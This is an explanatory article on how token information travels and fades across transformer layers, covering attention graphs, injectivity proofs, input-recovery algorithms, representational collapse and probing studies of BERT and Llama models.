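# Whether a token's information is lost across transformer layers, and what that means for measuring its influence

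## How a token's information travels through a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes the pieces of a text, called tokens, in parallel and passes information between them through attention, an operation that forms weighted averages over the tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. These models take in a text and compute a probability for every possible next token. Each token's information passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and attention mixes it with information from other tokens in every layer.

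This mixing makes it hard to tell which words of a document a model's answer depended on when it answers a question about that document. Several popular tools estimate this from the routes that attention opens between the words and the output. How much to trust these tools depends on whether a word's information gets lost along those routes and whether a long route weakens it.

### Tokens, positions and states

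A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token an ID number. The model uses that number to look up a vector, the token's embedding. The original transformer then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. Many newer models use rotary embeddings instead. *Curved Inference* (2025) explains that in these models the embedding enters the network unchanged and information about order comes in later, during attention.

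A token's position is its place in the sequence. If the word "the" appears at positions 3 and 17, the network keeps a separate vector for each. Every layer computes a new vector for each position. A state is the vector at one position after one layer. The original transformer's encoder had six layers and states of 512 numbers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers.

Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. For every position, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It scores how well the query at one position matches the key at another, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. The block then uses these weights to average the value vectors. If position 9 has a weight of 0.3 on position 4, for example, the value vector from position 4 is multiplied by 0.3 in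 position 9's average. Each layer has several attention heads, which perform this operation in parallel with their own weights, and the layer adds up their results.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that attention weights don't account for the magnitude of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes little. The weights are also hard to attribute to single tokens, because a position reads from single-token embeddings only in the first layer. In later layers, it reads from states that already blend several tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, criticise the many visualisations that present attention between these blended states as attention between words.

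Models that generate text from left to right also need a causal mask. Before the softmax, the mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Position 5 can therefore receive information only from positions 1 to 5, and only the last position can receive information from the whole text. Encoder models such as BERT, the model in Brunner and colleagues' experiments, have no causal mask, so every position can receive information from every other.

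The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It applies a linear transformation, a nonlinear function and a second linear transformation, with the same parameters at every position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention as carrying information across positions and the feed-forward block as processing the information that has arrived at each position.

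Neither block overwrites the state. Each adds its output to it:

state after attention = old state + attention output

new state = state after attention + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Information in the stream persists unless a later layer removes it, and the paper reports hints that some heads and neurons do this by adding the negative of what is already there. Space in the stream is probably scarce, because by layer 25 of a 50-layer model the earlier layers contain roughly a hundred neurons for each dimension of the stream. The stream at one position also carries information about tokens at other positions. A token's information can therefore stay where it entered, spread to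 other positions, or both, and later layers may remove it from any of them.

### The model as a layered graph

Researchers follow these movements by unrolling the model into a graph. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) uses one node for each position after each layer, plus a bottom row for the embeddings. An edge runs from position *j* in one row to position *i* in the next whenever *j* is not later than *i*, because the causal mask lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions. An edge to a different position is called a hop, and an edge that stays at the same position is called a residual step. A path is a chain of edges from an input token to a later state, usually the state at the last position after the last layer, from which the model computes the next token. *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (Li and Guo, 2026) builds the same kind of graph for arbitrary masks. It leaves out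 feed-forward blocks and normalisation because they act within a single position.

Each edge needs a weight to express how much passes along it. Jin and colleagues average the attention weights over all heads and then mix them half and half with the residual connection:

weight of a hop = ½ × attention weight

weight of a residual step = ½ × (attention weight of the position on itself + 1)

The usual way to weight the steps between layers is to split the weight equally between attention and the residual connection. If a position puts 0.3 of its attention on an earlier position and 0.2 on itself, the step from the earlier position gets half of 0.3, or 0.15, and the step from the position to itself gets 0.5 plus half of 0.2, or 0.6. Attention rollout, a score that combines all paths, uses the same split, but the split is a convention and isn't measured from the model being studied. In *Information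 Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) use the actual vectors, weighting each step by how close the vector it adds is to the resulting sum.

Whatever method is used, the attention weights describe a single run of the model on a single text. Replacing one token also changes the queries and keys, so other positions may read from different places. Elhage and colleagues separate this change in attention from the change in the information being moved with a thought experiment in which they record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second. In their simplified models, which contain only attention blocks, the output then becomes a linear function of the tokens. The layered graph shows the network with its attention weights fixed in this way, so it can miss the effect of a token that redirects attention.

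Every edge in the graph goes from one layer to the next, so a path from the bottom of a model with *L* layers to the top has exactly *L* edges, wherever it starts. In Qwen3-1.7B, the token just before the answer and a token a thousand places earlier both reach the answer by paths of 28 edges. Ferrando and Voita add a row of nodes between attention and feed-forward, which doubles the length of every path, to 56 edges in this model.

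### Hops and blocks

One way to measure path length is to count hops from one position to another, and "path length" means this count unless otherwise specified. A token's information can stay at its own position for 20 layers, hop once to the answer position and stay there to the end, which gives a path of length one. Another path may hop to a new position in every layer.

Both kinds of path exist for almost every pair of positions, but in very unequal numbers. A path with *k* hops is defined by which *k* layers the hops take place in and which *k* − 1 of the positions in between it stops at. For a token 100 positions before the answer in a 28-layer model, this gives 28 paths with one hop and 37,422 with two. The total is about 3 × 10²⁷ by the formula that Jin and colleagues use, and the average path has about 22 hops. This count treats all edges as open and ignores their weights, so it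 doesn't measure how much information travels along each path.

Vaswani and colleagues compare architectures by "maximum path length", which is similar to a count of hops. It is the minimum number of steps a signal needs to travel between the two positions that are hardest to connect. With full attention this number is constant, because any position can read directly from any other that the mask allows. If each position can read only a neighbourhood of size *r*, the number grows to about *n*/*r* for a text of *n* tokens. In a recurrent network, which passes information from one position to the next, it grows in proportion to *n*. They argued that shorter paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn, but this is a claim about training and does not establish how strongly a token acts in a trained model.

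The other candidate is the number of blocks that a path enters rather than skips. This count comes from image recognition research. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) observed in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that a signal in a network with residual connections can either enter or bypass each block. A network with *n* blocks therefore has 2ⁿ paths, most of which enter about half of the blocks. In a network with 54 blocks, more than 95 percent of the paths enter between 19 and 35 of them.

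*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) applied the idea to transformers. At each layer, a path either goes through one of *H* heads or bypasses the layer, so there are C(*L*, *l*) × *H*ˡ paths of length *l*, where C(*L*, *l*) is the number of ways to choose *l* layers out of *L*. With 12 layers of 12 heads each, there is one path of length zero, 144 of length one and nearly nine trillion of length twelve. Each path is defined by its heads and not by token positions, so it covers many routes between tokens. The graphs used in circuit research, the search for the components behind a particular behaviour, also leave out token positions. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), for example, the nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

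A path through a 28-layer model can pass through all 56 blocks without leaving its position, because feed-forward blocks add no hops and neither does an attention head through which a position reads from itself. Every hop does use an attention block, though, so a path with ten hops has passed through at least ten attention blocks.

The number of layers a path enters is easy to confuse with the number of hops it makes between positions, because both appear in the same algebra. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) write the model's sensitivity to its input as a product with one factor per layer, (*I* + *J*₁)(*I* + *J*₂) and so on. Here *I* stands for the residual connection, which passes the state on unchanged, and each *J* stands for what the layer adds. Multiplying out the product gives a sum. A term with one *J*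 describes direct paths with one attention edge, and a term with two describes paths from *s* to *t* through some position *u*, which they call two-hop paths. But the number of *J*s in a term is the number of layers entered, which equals the number of hops only if *u* differs from both *s* and *t*.

### An example network

A small network makes the differences between measures of influence easy to calculate. It has two layers and 22 positions: a first token *s*, twenty middle tokens, and a final answer position *t*. The edge weights are as follows.

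| Layer | Position that reads | Reads from, with edge weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s* | itself 1 |
| 1 | each middle token | *s* 0.25, itself 0.75 |
| 1 | *t* | itself 1 |
| 2 | *t* | each middle token 0.04, *s* 0.05, itself 0.15 |

The weights at each reading position sum to one, and in layer 2 the twenty middle tokens together receive 0.80 of the weight at *t*. A position's weight on itself includes whatever the residual connection preserves. A self-weight of 0.15 could not arise under the half-and-half recipe, which gives every residual step at least 0.5. The numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic. The answer comes from the final state at *t*, so what the other positions read in layer 2 doesn't affect it.

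A path from *s* to *t* has two edges, so its position after layer 1 determines it. The only path with a single hop stays at *s* in layer 1, through a residual step of weight 1, and then hops to *t* with weight 0.05. The other twenty paths each hop to a different middle token with weight 0.25 and then to *t* with weight 0.04. Because *t* reads only itself in layer 1, no path can hop to *t* in that layer and stay there, as one could if all edges were open.

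### Four meanings of "lost"

The claim that a token's information "gets lost" across the layers can mean four different things, and each needs a different test.

Saying that a token's information is lost can mean that no method could recover the token from the deeper states. This would happen if two texts that differ only in that token led to identical states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, study the opposite property, injectivity, which means that different inputs always give different states.

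A weaker claim is that the token is no longer readable at its own position. Brunner and colleagues test this by training a decoder to predict the input token from the state at its position, and they define the token's identifiability as the decoder's success rate. If the decoder fails, the information may still be at other positions, or a better decoder might have found it.

Different layers may also encode the same feature differently, which *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes as representational drift. A decoder fitted to one layer can then fail at another even though the information is still there.

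Finally, the token may have no effect on the output. Jin and colleagues test for this by replacing a token with another of the same kind and measuring how far the model's preference for its answer shifts. Replacing "a" with "the" in a long document will change the final state slightly, but the answer may well stay the same. Anyone auditing a model's answer, for instance to find out which retrieved passage it rests on, needs to know which of these meanings applies, because whether a decoder can recover a token at its own position doesn't show whether that token affected the answer.

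## Whether the input can still be recovered from deep layers

A token is lost in the strictest sense only if different texts lead to identical states. Nikolaou and colleagues call this a collision and prove that it has probability zero in an idealised transformer.

### Why collisions have probability zero

The theorem covers models with a causal mask, a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. It concerns the state at the last position after the last layer.

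The proof starts from two fixed texts, *s* and *s*′, and treats their final states as functions of the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Embeddings, attention, normalisation and feed-forward blocks are all real-analytic functions of these parameters, which means that near any point each of them equals a convergent power series. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic too, so the whole model has this property. So does the squared distance between the two final states *r*:

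*h*(θ) = ‖*r*(*s*; θ) − *r*(*s*′; θ)‖²

The two texts collide wherever *h* is zero. A real-analytic function can't be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere. The sine function, for example, has infinitely many zeros, but they are isolated points, and a number picked at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of them. With more parameters, the zeros form sets of measure zero, which have no volume, just as a curve on a plane has no area.

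A single parameter setting at which the two final states differ is then enough to show that *h* is not zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues build one by hand. If the texts differ at the last position, they switch off the blocks, so the final state is just the embedding plus the position vector. If the texts differ earlier, they make one attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. There are only finitely many pairs of texts up to the maximum length, so the settings that cause any collision still have measure zero, and a random initialisation avoids them with probability one.

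Training for any finite number of steps has zero probability of moving the parameters into this set, so the probability of a collision remains zero. One step of gradient descent takes θ to θ − η∇*L*(θ), where *L* is the training loss and η is the step size. This map is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero, so it can't flatten a region of parameter space that has volume into a set that has none. The proof requires step sizes between 0 and 1, and it also covers training on small batches.

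The result also assumes that the initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, although normalisation gains usually start at a fixed value. It further assumes that the activation function in the feed-forward blocks is real-analytic. This excludes the older ReLU function, which is zero for every negative input but not for positive ones. The paper reports real-analytic activations in all 18 of the widely used models it checked. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the last position's state after every layer and to the Adam optimiser, but does not cover common practices such as clipping gradients and updating parameters in low precision. On a real computer, parameters can take only finitely many values, so an argument about volume gives no strict guarantee.

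The argument also has a gap for models with rotary embeddings, because the hand-built setting for texts of different lengths relies on a position vector added to the embedding. Without that vector, a text that repeats one token throughout has the same representation as longer versions of itself, whatever the parameters, because its value vectors are all equal and their average is the same for any attention weights. Many models avoid this case by placing a special start token before every text, since the attention on that token can change with the length.

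### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed corpus and Python code, and compared the last-position states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They found no collision in any model at any layer. The smallest distances were these:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
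|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

All of these distances are far above 0.000001, the threshold below which a pair would have counted as a collision. The closest pairs inspected were near-duplicates, typically pieces of code that differed only in a few newlines at the end.

A random sample can miss rare collisions, so they also ran an exhaustive test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest, appended every token of the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. Again, they found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, which fits Gemma's vocabulary (about 34 billion pairs per prompt) but not GPT-2's, whose 50,257 tokens yield only about 13 billion pairs across all ten prompts. Two continuations of the same prompt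 differ only in their last token, whose embedding enters the residual stream at the position being compared, so the test is much weaker evidence about tokens early in a text.

### Reading the text back from the states

If no two texts share their states, the states determine the text, and the same paper presents an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers it. SIPIT needs the model and the states at all positions after some layer. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "red", "green" and "blue", and the hidden text is "blue red". SIPIT runs the model on each word alone and compares the resulting state with the observed state at position 1. Only "blue" matches. It then runs "blue red", "blue green" and "blue blue" and compares their states at position 2 with the observed one. Only "blue red" matches. SIPIT can recover the tokens one at a time because the causal mask makes each state depend only on the tokens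 up to its position.

For a text of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of size *V*, SIPIT needs at most *T* × *V* trials. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about a million, whereas there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible texts. In practice it needs far fewer trials, because it adjusts an estimate of the unknown embedding to reduce the mismatch and tries the nearest tokens first. On 100 texts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per text, compared with more than an hour for trying tokens in random order. With a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, it made no errors on 50 ten-token texts and tried about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary per token.

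Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a variant that keeps adjusting the vector and picks a real token only once, at the end. They used the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small at all positions, with 10-token texts. Their standard configuration recovered 66.9 percent of the texts exactly. Twice as many optimisation steps and five times as many candidates raised this to 97.5 percent. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered every text and was 27 to 47 times faster. The variant failed mostly on common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. These are failures of the search, since the correct token does reproduce the observed state when the algorithm tries it. Errors are also detectable, because the mismatch between predicted and observed states jumps at the first wrong token and then keeps growing.

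Both methods use the state at a token's own position to recover that token. Recovering the whole text from the last position alone is much harder. By the theorem, that single state determines the whole text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient recovery algorithm to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained a second network to rebuild the text from the last position's final state. With small Llama and Qwen models, the network correctly identified about 35 percent of the tokens in 16-token texts, but only between 5 and 6 percent in 512-token texts. In a separate test on smaller transformers, also at 512 tokens, accuracy was 5.0 percent for a model trained to predict the next token and 4.7 percent for one with random, untrained parameters.

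A larger decoder with more training might do better, because Badger limited the computing time to about a day on one modern GPU. Models trained specifically to reproduce their input packed far more of it into a single vector, so the width of the state is not the main obstacle. Badger argues that next-token prediction usually needs only a few earlier tokens, so training does little to make a model keep the rest in an easily readable form.

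### States that differ but lie too close together

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that two different texts can have arbitrarily close final states at the last position, which they call representational collapse. The two texts are identical except that one has an extra copy of the last token at the end. The difference between their final states shrinks to zero as the texts get longer, provided that the states stay bounded and positional information fades to zero with distance.

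The effect comes from averaging. If a position spreads its attention evenly and the last token doesn't occur earlier in the text, that token has a weight of 1/*n* in the original text, and its two copies together have a weight of 2/(*n* + 1) in the longer one. With 100 tokens the weight rises by about 0.01, and with 1,000 tokens by about 0.001. The residual connection can't separate the two texts either, because both end in the same token and so start from the same embedding at the last position. The difference is therefore small after the first layer, and the proof extends this result to the remaining layers one at a time. The assumption about positional information is necessary, because there is a counterexample with two alternating sequences of scores, shifted by one place, for which the attention weights never converge.

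They then measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking the model how many ones a sequence contained and comparing its last-layer states for sequences that differed by a single extra one. At around 50 ones, the difference was close to the limit of the machine's precision. With randomly chosen digits in front, the states stayed distinct at greater lengths, though the difference still tended to shrink as the sequence grew. When the task was to copy a long row of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well separated.

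Low-precision arithmetic makes the problem appear sooner. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which consecutive numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128, or about 0.008, apart. A change of 0.001 in a coordinate of that size will usually disappear in rounding. If rounding removes every difference between the states of two texts, nothing computed from the state can distinguish them, although exact arithmetic would have kept them distinct. Barbero and colleagues also found that Gemini 1.5, a model from 2024, often answered 100 when asked to add up or count long rows of ones. Collapse could cause such errors, but the researchers interpret that answer as the model guessing a familiar number instead of counting.

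The collapse is consistent with the injectivity theorem. The theorem fixes a maximum length, and a finite collection of different states always has a smallest distance greater than zero, but the theorem gives no lower bound on that distance. Barbero and colleagues let the length grow without limit, and the distance between their two states shrinks towards zero without having to reach it. Different states may still be too close for the model to use the difference. The search through 5 billion pairs provides little evidence about this case because ordinary prompts seldom contain long runs of one token, though its closest pairs, with their extra newlines at the end, resemble the texts in the collapse theorem.

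von Strauss proves that no two states can merge if rounding moves each of them by less than half the smallest distance between any two. In Llama-3.1-8B's last layer, the smallest distance is 0.620, so each state can safely move by less than 0.31. In tests on the Llama and Qwen families, no states collided in bfloat16 or after rounding to 8 bits. With 4 bits, which leave at most 16 possible values per coordinate, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in deep layers. The rounding used one scale for a whole layer, so a few extreme coordinates could make the steps large for all the others. These collisions don't conflict with SIPIT's success on a 4-bit model, because there the weights were rounded, not the states. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model whose states can still take many values.

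### Whether depth pulls texts apart

In all three models in the table, the smallest distance rises from the first layer to the last, by a factor of 620 in Llama-3.1-8B. Nikolaou and colleagues take such increases as a sign that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between texts. But the states also get longer. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm (length) of a typical state vector grows by about 4.5 percent per layer through most of the network, so the vector is about five times as long at layer 41 as at layer 5. A plausible reason is that each block normalises the state before processing it. Removing old content exactly is then difficult, and it is easier for a model to outweigh it by adding larger vectors.

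If every state becomes five times as long, all distances become five times as large, and the texts are no easier to tell apart. von Strauss therefore divided the distances by the average norm in each layer. The normalised distances stayed roughly stable across layers. These figures describe the closest one percent of neighbours rather than the single closest pair, so they can't fully account for the factor of 620. Part of that increase may be real separation, because two texts that end in the same token start from the same embedding at the last position, and one layer of attention has done little to move them apart.

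Longer states don't give much protection against rounding either. In floating-point formats such as bfloat16, rounding error grows in proportion to the number being rounded, so the ratio of distance to norm matters there too. A greater raw distance helps only against noise of a fixed size.

### What a layer can and cannot add

Even if deeper layers did separate texts more clearly, they could not add information about the input. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), measures how much knowing *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

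*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

The model computes each layer's states from the previous layer's states alone, so the states at all positions together can never contain more information about the text than they did a layer earlier. They contain the same amount if the arithmetic is exact and different texts never produce the same states, but rounding can lose information.

The inequality does not apply to one position taken alone, because a position also receives information from others. Suppose attention copies a name from position 2 to position 9 in layer 3, a head in layer 10 cancels most of it at position 9, and attention copies it there again in layer 15. A decoder applied only to position 9 would show the name becoming almost unreadable and then returning, though the model as a whole had lost nothing because the name remained at position 2 throughout.

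With a causal mask, a position can't get its own token back in this way. Earlier positions never received that token, and the mask blocks later ones. Once the state at a position has lost its token, it can regain only what can be guessed from the preceding words, as "York" can be guessed from "New". In an encoder such as BERT, neighbours on both sides may have copied the token and can return it. This difference affects how to interpret the results of decoders trained to identify the token at a position.

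### What recoverability says about influence

A token can be fully recoverable and still make no difference to the answer. Nikolaou and colleagues added the same ending, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", to 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each. The predicted next word was always "dog", but the final states still distinguished the passages. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, any two states were at least 6.2 apart, ten times the smallest distance in the main test.

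Even when input tokens don't change which token the model outputs, they probably change its probability slightly. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that the next-token probabilities normally determine the final state up to a linear transformation. They trained a network to reconstruct prompts from these probabilities. For Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 24 percent of prompts exactly from one generation step and 51 percent from 64 steps. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, under mild conditions on the parameters, no two system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation) produce exactly the same distribution of responses.

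A useful measure of influence has to express how much a token changes the output. Practically every token changes it to some degree, so counting any change as influence would not help find the passage behind an answer. Injectivity gives no lower bound on the size of the change. The closest measurement here is von Strauss's ratio of the distance between two final states to the number of tokens in which the texts differ. In the hardest one percent of pairs, this ratio tends to fall as texts get longer. But the pairs were random, and two random texts differ at almost every position, so the divisor grows with length, which by itself lowers the ratio. Measuring the effect of one token requires pairs that differ only in that token.

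It is safer to infer a lack of influence from a loss of information. If two texts give exactly the same final state at the last position, the model assigns the same probabilities to the next token, so the tokens that differ have no influence on that prediction. They may still influence later predictions, because each newly generated token can attend to the earlier positions. Near-collapse weakens an effect without removing it. Barbero and colleagues analyse this weakening separately and call it over-squashing.

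The theorem applies regardless of path length. Two texts of a thousand tokens end in different states whether they differ in the first token or the last, so we can't use recoverability to tell which of these tokens matters more to the answer.

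## How much of a token stays readable at its own position

SIPIT, the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, can run the whole model on candidate tokens. Most studies of token identity use a much weaker tool, a small decoder called a probe. They train the probe on example states from one layer, then test whether it can identify the tokens behind new states. A probe works from a single state and can't run the model, so it may fail where SIPIT succeeds. The probe's success rate measures how easily a token can be read at its own position.

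### Two measures that can disagree

Brunner and colleagues call a state identifiable if some function maps it back to its input token. Nobody can try every function, so they train one for each layer. The function turns a state into a vector of the same kind as the model's input vectors, and the decoder then names whichever token of the same text has the nearest input vector. Identifiability is the success rate:

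identifiability = tokens named correctly / tokens tested

Contribution share measures how strongly a state depends on one input token compared with all the others. Let *x*ᵢ be the input vector at position *i*, and *e*ⱼ the state at position *j* after some layer. The derivative ∂*e*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ describes how the state moves when that input vector changes very slightly, and its norm gives the size of the movement. Brunner and colleagues divide this by the total for all input tokens, a method they call Hidden Token Attribution:

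share of token *i* in state *j* = ‖∂*e*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂*e*ⱼ/∂*x*ₖ‖

A token's share of the state at its position doesn't determine how accurately it can be decoded from that state. Suppose that a token *u* and its neighbour *v* can each be 0 or 1, and that the state at *u*'s position consists of two numbers, 0.1*u* and 0.9*v*. The share of *u* is only 10 percent, but a decoder can always recover *u* from the first number. If the state is instead the single number *u* + *v*, the share of *u* is 50 percent, but a decoder can't tell from a sum of 1 which token was the 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the best possible decoder identifies *u* correctly in only 75 percent of cases.

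### Identity and mixing in BERT

Brunner and colleagues applied both measures to BERT-Base, a 12-layer encoder from 2018 whose states have 768 numbers. They used 408 sentence pairs from a paraphrase corpus, with 21,723 tokens in total. They trained the decoders on 70 percent of the pairs and tested them on held-out pairs. At the last layer, a linear decoder still identified 93 percent of the tokens.

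That figure comes from an easy version of the task, in which the decoder picks the right token from about 58 in the same text rather than from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000. Random guessing succeeds 1.7 percent of the time. BERT's input vectors also contain the position, so a decoder that recovered only the position would score well too. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after the third layer, so position probably doesn't explain the whole result.

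The lookup works much less well without training. When the states were compared directly with the input vectors, most tokens stayed identifiable up to layer 4, and the share then fell steadily. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) followed single words through a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, comparing each state with the whole vocabulary. In its example, "ashamed" remained the closest match to its own state through layer 9, fell to second at layer 10, and was no longer in the top five at layer 11. By the last layer, the closest matches for many positions were special markers or unrelated words such as "scenery". This is one word in one review, but together with the 93 percent it suggests that BERT's late layers still contain the tokens' information, in a different form from the one it had at the input.

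The contribution shares in the paraphrase texts give a very different impression:

| After layer | Median share of a token in its own state | States in which another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After one layer, the median share of a position's state that comes from its own token is below a third. Nouns, verbs and adjectives keep more of their own state than prepositions and determiners do. Most of the contribution from other tokens comes from nearby ones. The nearest neighbours contribute most at every depth, although distant tokens' share grows in the later layers.

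A token's share can fall simply because other tokens contribute more, so it doesn't measure how much of the token is left. If a state becomes sensitive to ten new tokens and stays as sensitive to its own, its own token's share still drops. Shares also depend on the number of tokens. In a second dataset, where texts averaged 11 tokens instead of 58, the shares were slightly larger at all layers. An equal split among 58 tokens would give each 1.7 percent, so a median of 10.7 percent is still about six times an equal share.

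### Why a small share is enough

In the last layer, another token contributes more than the original token to 30 percent of the states, but the decoder misidentifies the original in only 7 percent. So at least 23 percent of the tokens can be identified even though they aren't the largest contributor to their own state.

This is possible because a state has many dimensions and identifying a token takes little information, about 6 bits to pick one out of 58 and about 15 to pick one out of 30,000. Suppose a state is the sum of ten vectors of length 1, one from the token itself and nine from its neighbours, so that the token's share is 10 percent. Attention multiplies the neighbours' vectors by its own matrices, which can turn them in other directions. If those directions are random in 768 dimensions, they hardly overlap with the token's own. A decoder that measures how far the state extends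 along each candidate's direction then scores the correct token at about 1 and a wrong one at about 0, each give or take 0.1, so the correct token stands out clearly even among 30,000 candidates.

Real states are less tidy than random vectors, and the decoder must learn which directions to read. But the example explains how a token can be heavily mixed with others and still be highly identifiable. It also shows that a token would become unreadable if other content lay along the same directions, as in the sum *u* + *v*, rather than simply because its share was small.

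### How the training objective decides what fades

BERT's training may have made its tokens unusually easy to identify. It learns by masked language modelling, in which 15 percent of the tokens become prediction targets. Training replaces most of these with a blank and a few with random words, and leaves the rest unchanged. The model has to predict each original word from the state at its position, which pushes the last layer to encode the word that belongs there. A left-to-right model has to predict the next word instead.

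In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained six-layer transformers with the same architecture, initial parameters and training text on three tasks: left-to-right language modelling, masked language modelling and translation from English. At each layer, they estimated the mutual information between a state and its input token, using the encoder for the translation model.

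Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors of 512 numbers, so they first sorted the states into groups. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and used a clustering algorithm to divide the states of each layer into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors. They then computed

*I*(token; cluster) = Σ *p*(*t*, *c*) log [*p*(*t*, *c*) / (*p*(*t*) *p*(*c*))]

where *p*(*t*, *c*) is the proportion of states that belong to token *t* and lie in cluster *c*. If a cluster contains only states of "is", the cluster label gives the token away. If half of its states belong to "is" and half to "are", one bit of uncertainty remains.

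In the left-to-right model, information about the input token fell from layer to layer. It fell much less in the translation encoder, presumably because translation depends on the exact words. In the masked model, it fell through the lower layers and rose again in the top two. Voita and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate check, in which they mixed 1,000 states of a word with 9,000 states of the ten words most similar to it and counted how often a state's closest neighbours belonged to the same word. In the left-to-right model, for example, the states of "is", "are", "was" and "were" blended together towards the top layers, while the masked model separated them again.

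Information about the input token rises at the top of the masked model because the model is forming a prediction, which in ordinary text is the same word as the input, rather than recovering the input as such. Voita and colleagues tested this by looking only at positions where they had replaced the word with a random one, so that the input token and the token to be predicted were different. At these positions, information about the input token kept falling and information about the token to be predicted rose.

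The causal mask alone would prevent such a return in the left-to-right model, but the translation encoder has no causal mask, and identity doesn't return there either. The two encoders had the same data, depth and architecture, so the difference between them must come from what each was trained to do. BERT's 93 percent is therefore a poor guide to the models that generate text today.

The study is weaker evidence about whether a token is still recoverable. Clusters reflect the largest differences between states, so a token that survives only as a small component will hardly affect which cluster its state falls into. A linear decoder can pick out such a component. The falling curves therefore show that token identity stops being a dominant feature of the states, but a trained decoder might still have found most of the tokens.

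### Token erasure in Llama models

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on two larger left-to-right models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, each with 32 layers. For every layer, they trained one probe to identify the token at the current position, and others to identify the three tokens before it and the one after it. The probes chose from the whole vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens for Llama-2-7b and 128,000 for Llama-3-8b. They were trained on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

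On ordinary text from the same collection, the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually through the layers while their accuracy for the next token rose, much as in the small left-to-right model of Voita and colleagues. But at some positions the decline was sudden. Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on short factual prompts that the models completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama-2-7b. At the last token of the prompt's subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens collapsed within the early layers. It dropped much less at the subject's first and middle tokens. The same collapse appeared at the ends of names in Wikipedia articles and at the ends of words that the tokeniser splits into several pieces, such as "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

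Feucht and colleagues argue that the effect isn't due to the probes' training data containing too few names, because unfamiliar names should then have caused errors at the first and middle tokens as well. They also found that the token sequences in the test were about equally rare in that data whether or not they belonged to a subject. The effect seems specific to units of several tokens, since the probes identified the preceding token almost every time when a subject was a single token.

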